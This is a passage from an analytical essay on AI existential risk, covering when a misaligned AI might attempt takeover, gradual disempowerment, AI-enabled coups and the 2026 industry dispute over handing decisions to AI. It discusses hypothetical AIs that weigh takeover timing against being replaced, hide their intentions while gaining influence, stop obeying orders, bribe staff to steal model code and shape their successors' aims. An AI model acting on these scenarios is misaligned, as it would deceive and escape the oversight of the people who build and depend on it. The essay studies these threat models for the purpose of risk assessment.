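An AI that is fairly unlikely to be replaced does best by waiting three years, while one that has a 50 percent chance of being replaced each year does best by trying immediately.

An AI's chances of taking over could improve with time as hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on it, or as legitimate AI projects become so common that a hostile one no longer stands out. The AI could also encourage these changes. One reader who replied to Carlsmith expects such AIs to choose actions that look harmless but make a later takeover easier.

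Time can also help the defenders. If better security and monitoring held the AI's chance of success after a year to 35 percent, a 20 percent risk of being replaced before then would lower its overall chance to 28 percent, and it would do better to try now. Delay therefore helps people if they use it to strengthen their defences faster than they increase their dependence on AI.

### Why some AIs might act too early

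Developers replace their leading models often, so a model whose aims differ from its successor's may have only a few months to act. A rival AI with other aims may also take control first. Both pressures could lead a fairly weak AI to try to take control and fail publicly, which would warn people of the danger.

Mistakes also make early attempts more likely. An AI cannot easily test people's defences without revealing itself, so some AIs will overestimate their chances. If there are 20 misaligned systems and each has a 10 percent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one acts too soon is 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰). The figure would be lower if the systems had similar training and so tended to make the same judgement.

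This is a good reason to expect some early failures, but those failures may not reveal the most dangerous AIs. When developers remove the systems that act rashly, the patient ones remain, and they too can learn from the failures.

An AI also loses less by being replaced if it expects the next model to share its aims. AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Writing the code gives a hostile model more opportunities to influence its successor's aims, though it does not by itself let the model choose them.

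### Small yearly risks

If AIs can wait, a quiet year is weak evidence of safety. Even a risk that really is small in any one year can become large over time. If the chance of disaster is *h* in each year that humanity reaches safely, the chance of disaster within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

| Risk each year | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 39% |
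| 2% | 18% | 40% | 64% |
| 5% | 40% | 72% | 92% |

The same arithmetic applies to the covert-action argument, because people have to stop every attempt. Even if they stop 90 percent of attempts, one attempt every two years gives a 41 percent chance that at least one succeeds within ten years.

A constant yearly risk is a convenient assumption. If AIs are waiting for better odds, the risk would start low and rise. A risk of 0.1 percent in the first year that doubled every year would add up to only 3 percent over five years but 72 percent over ten. But people might also learn from each failed attempt and build AI systems that help catch the next one. A risk of 5 percent in the first year that halved every year would add up to about 10 percent over ten years and would hardly grow after that. Someone who puts the total long-run risk near 10 percent needs to believe something like this, because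 even a low yearly risk would eventually add up to far more than 10 percent if it didn't fall.

### Gaining power lawfully

An AI that wants resources may have better options than a secret attack. In the discussion of Carlsmith's framework, Matthew Barnett argues that an AI could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy a huge number of paperclips. War uses up resources, somebody might expose the plan early, and rival AIs would have reason to fight back. Barnett concludes that trade and compromise will often suit an AI better, even if it does not share human values.

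This is a strong argument against expecting a violent takeover by an AI that is unsure of winning. But Barnett concedes that it doesn't apply to a lawful, peaceful takeover in which people hand over control. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied with two examples. AIs might create an ideology so persuasive that people willingly starve to feed the robot economy. Or they might get politicians to legalise heat pollution from robot factories, which then multiply across the ocean floor until the oceans boil. He admits these cases are extreme, but the factories in the second would be highly visible.

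Paul Christiano described more ordinary ways to lose control of AI in *What failure looks like* (2019). His first scenario starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals people can measure. For example, reported crimes are easier to measure than actual crimes, so an AI told to reduce crime might make crimes harder to report. People would notice the early cases and choose better measures. But as AI systems became more capable and the economy more complicated, people would no longer be able to follow how the systems satisfied those measures.

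Companies would then profit by manipulating customers and regulators, while advisers persuaded investors that their money was changing the world. Many people would sense that something was wrong, but they would also be getting richer, and experts would disagree about whether the changes were bad. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. Christiano writes that there "may not be any discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

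This scenario doesn't require an AI that plans to take over. The covert-action argument is about catching an enemy in time, but here people would have to agree that an apparently successful economy was taking away their control.

In Christiano's second scenario, the AIs do seek influence. They behave well to gain it, until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack leaves society unable to recover if many automated systems fail together. The AIs then stop cooperating. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and the machines ignore it. Kokotajlo points out in the comments that this closely resembles Bostrom's covert preparation. The AIs hide their intentions, but their work in companies, police forces and armies is public, and people have asked them to do it.

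Christiano also thinks that people who stop small failures may never see a medium-sized one. They would then have no clear warning before a failure too large to survive. In the comments, though, he considered it most likely that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently even if AI improves slowly and no AI coordinates with others to seek power. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has long gone to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy.

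If AI does work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human workers or close human supervision will lose to companies that don't. People then lose wages, along with the power to strike or to influence companies by what they buy. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. It may also have AI that helps it influence what they think.

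Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people start with 60 percent of all income, and their income grows by 3 percent a year while the economy grows by 30 percent. After ten years, people are about a third richer, but their share has fallen to 6 percent. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and materials until many people cannot afford necessities.

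Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters might fail to stop this even if they noticed it, because economic, political and cultural changes reinforce each other. Voters could ask the state to protect jobs, for example, but companies that had grown rich from AI could lobby against them and pay for campaigns to change public opinion. Making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not solve the problem, because a company's perfectly obedient AI would still help it replace its workers.

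The mechanism is plausible, but it's uncertain how far it would go. People who no longer worked could still own shares, vote and receive public payments, and governments have often restricted profitable businesses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose power. Mass unemployment could instead cause political upheaval that stopped companies from building data centres, or a fall in consumer spending that left them short of money. Such a crisis would be harmful, but it might halt the process before the loss of control became permanent.

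Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could lead to extinction, but for extinction to follow, people would have to lose both their influence and their access to food and other necessities.

### People who use AI to seize power

A small group could also use obedient AI to seize control of a country. Coup leaders normally need help from soldiers, police and officials, many of whom might refuse or warn others. AI systems could replace much of that help. In Grimes's model of secrets, a plot that needs 20 people is about a hundred times less likely to leak in a given year than one that needs 2,000, as long as the chance of a leak is small.

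Some coups would still need secrecy. An engineer might secretly train a military AI to obey one person, and an inspector could expose the plot by finding that hidden loyalty. But a president or prime minister could openly replace soldiers and civil servants with AI, one department at a time, and say the aim was to save money. Everyone would see the replacements, and people would argue about what the leader intended to do with them.

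Better alignment could make such a coup easier, since the leader needs an AI that follows orders. A coup attempt could also give a misaligned AI a chance to take power. The plotters would have to trust the AI with weapons and government systems, and they could not easily ask outsiders to check it without revealing their plan.

Whether this counts toward p(doom) depends on the definition. A permanent dictatorship run by a person would be a catastrophe, but some humans would still control the future. It would clearly count as disempowerment of humanity as a whole only if the AI later displaced the dictator.

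In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen worries more about the power advanced AI gives than about who controls it. Even an AI that is purely a tool would speed up science, and many of the resulting discoveries could have both good and terrible uses. He also dislikes the phrase "probability of doom", because people at AI companies use it as though the outcome did not depend on their choices.

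In a later essay, Nielsen asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, easily made technology that could kill most or all of humanity. Nobody knows of one, but an AI far better than people at science might find one. Nielsen's example of a group that might want one is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that recruited more than 10,000 people and tried to bring about the apocalypse. Its attacks killed dozens of people, but according to a historian Nielsen cites, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million.

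Nielsen thinks safeguards in individual AI systems would not solve the problem, because people can remove them or build systems without them. He considers much alignment work counterproductive because it makes powerful AI easier to sell without making the world less vulnerable to what the AI discovers.

His argument avoids the covert-action argument by assuming a smaller action. A cult with a cheap weapon would still have to hide, but it might need only a laboratory and a few members instead of factories and an army.

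Nielsen says the best reply to his argument relies on ordinary institutions. Governments could control laboratory equipment, screen orders for dangerous genetic material and use AI to help the police. He agrees that responding to problems as they arise has worked for most technologies, but doubts that institutions could keep up with a superintelligence. One reader objected that an aligned AI could foresee dangerous technologies and refuse to develop them. That would help if almost everyone used such an AI, but Nielsen worries that some people would not. The reply and the objection are both good reasons to doubt that disaster is inevitable, but neither relies on large-scale action being hard to hide.

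### Which extinction scenarios need secrecy

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman divide events that kill all or almost all humans into five groups. Either nobody intended to kill, or the intention came from a state, another institution, a few individuals or an AI. Every possible case fits at least one group. The paper gives a scenario for each group, which makes it possible to check where secrecy matters. The last column of the table follows from these scenarios but is not part of the taxonomy.

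| Who intends to kill | What happens | What has to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and outcompete people, solar panels replace farms, and most people starve | Nothing |
| States | Countries give drone fleets automatic rules for retaliation, and a border incident grows into a world war | Nothing |
| An institution | Robotics companies fight their governments, and one releases a biological weapon | The weapons programme, but not the company's robot army |
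| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse a worldwide attack in a simulation, then carry it out | The plot |
| An AI | An AI bribes an employee to steal the code of a more capable system, takes over the internet and many robots, and wins a war with human allies | The theft and the preparations, until the AI announces that it is in control |

Two of the five stories need no secrecy, and in two others the secret is a fairly small project. The terrorists' worldwide attack might require a larger secret project, depending on how many people and machines it used. The AI in the last story secretly builds a large robot workforce, but only after it has won the war, when the survivors no longer have the power to investigate. None of the stories clearly requires anyone to hide a huge industrial project while people could still stop it.

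This does not mean that two-fifths of the risk comes from open routes, because Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities and chose the stories to illustrate what could happen. They could have written about a state that builds its weapons in secret, or an AI that has to hide a large factory. Some of their open scenarios also require people to make many bad decisions in public. In the first, voters and lawmakers would have to keep giving robots more rights while food supplies shrank.

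The stories show that an estimate of extinction risk cannot rest solely on the argument that large-scale action is hard to hide. Someone could be certain that no AI could secretly build an army and still worry about two countries building armies in the open.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should give up some of their power willingly. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, raised the subject in a lecture at Harvard in October, which he published the next month as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his claim that the industry largely expects AI to take increasing control of companies and governments. Ball said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable,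 not because they agree it is good, and he urged his audience to reject the consensus.

In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone at a large AI laboratory who fits Ball's description. He did not want a benevolent AI to rule humanity but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed. He still thought that outcome "much better than what I actually fear most", which was that everyone might die.

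In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Mills quoted a February interview in which Amodei said "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives depend on a decision. Amodei had also said that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

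Executives at rival companies had already begun to criticise the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

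Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He opposed letting AI govern but thought it was often desirable to let it do a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also wanted people to supervise AI that helps to build its successors. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Mills quotes him accusing rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

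Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei. The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its story.

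The evidence about what Anthropic's employees believe is thin, because it comes from unnamed sources and describes only some employees. Amodei, Altman and Wang all publicly oppose letting AI rule. Their companies also sell AI that does more and more work without a person checking each step.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is reasonable, but many small tasks can add up to governing. Suppose a tax office uses AI to choose whom to audit, write the letters and decide the appeals. Officials still set the policy, but if AI also writes the reports they use to judge that policy, they may have little independent basis for changing it. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if everyone agreed with Amodei and Altman about who should govern.

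### Whether open routes are easier to stop

The best defence of a moderate estimate is that people have many chances to object to changes they can see. They don't have to find a hidden enemy first, and they can vote, strike, sue or stop buying a product. A mistake in one country can also warn others.

People might have useful AI on their side too. In the discussion of Christiano's scenarios, Carl Shulman argues that a long, slow decline is unlikely because it would be unstable. If people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will use it to improve alignment further and undo most of the damage, but if they can no longer undo it, they will soon lose control almost completely. On this view, people who still have reliable AI when the trouble starts have a good chance of recovery.

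Christiano gave a less hopeful account of the later stages on the podcast AXRP in 2021. He said that once people have made a collective system of AIs much more powerful than themselves, they have no alternative to it, and it could stop them from taking the power back. Nielsen makes a similar point about the off switch, arguing that even if people decided Facebook did more harm than good, they would struggle to close it because so many people and powerful interests depend on it.

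How quickly people lose the ability to reverse course matters more than how many opportunities they get. If they had a 20 percent chance of reversing course in each of ten years, they would have an 89 percent chance of succeeding at some point. If the yearly chance instead halved each year as they lost money and influence, the total would be only 35 percent, and more than half of that would come from the first year. Open routes are therefore easier to stop than hidden ones mainly at the beginning, when people still have power but the benefits of AI are most obvious and the harm is easiest to doubt.
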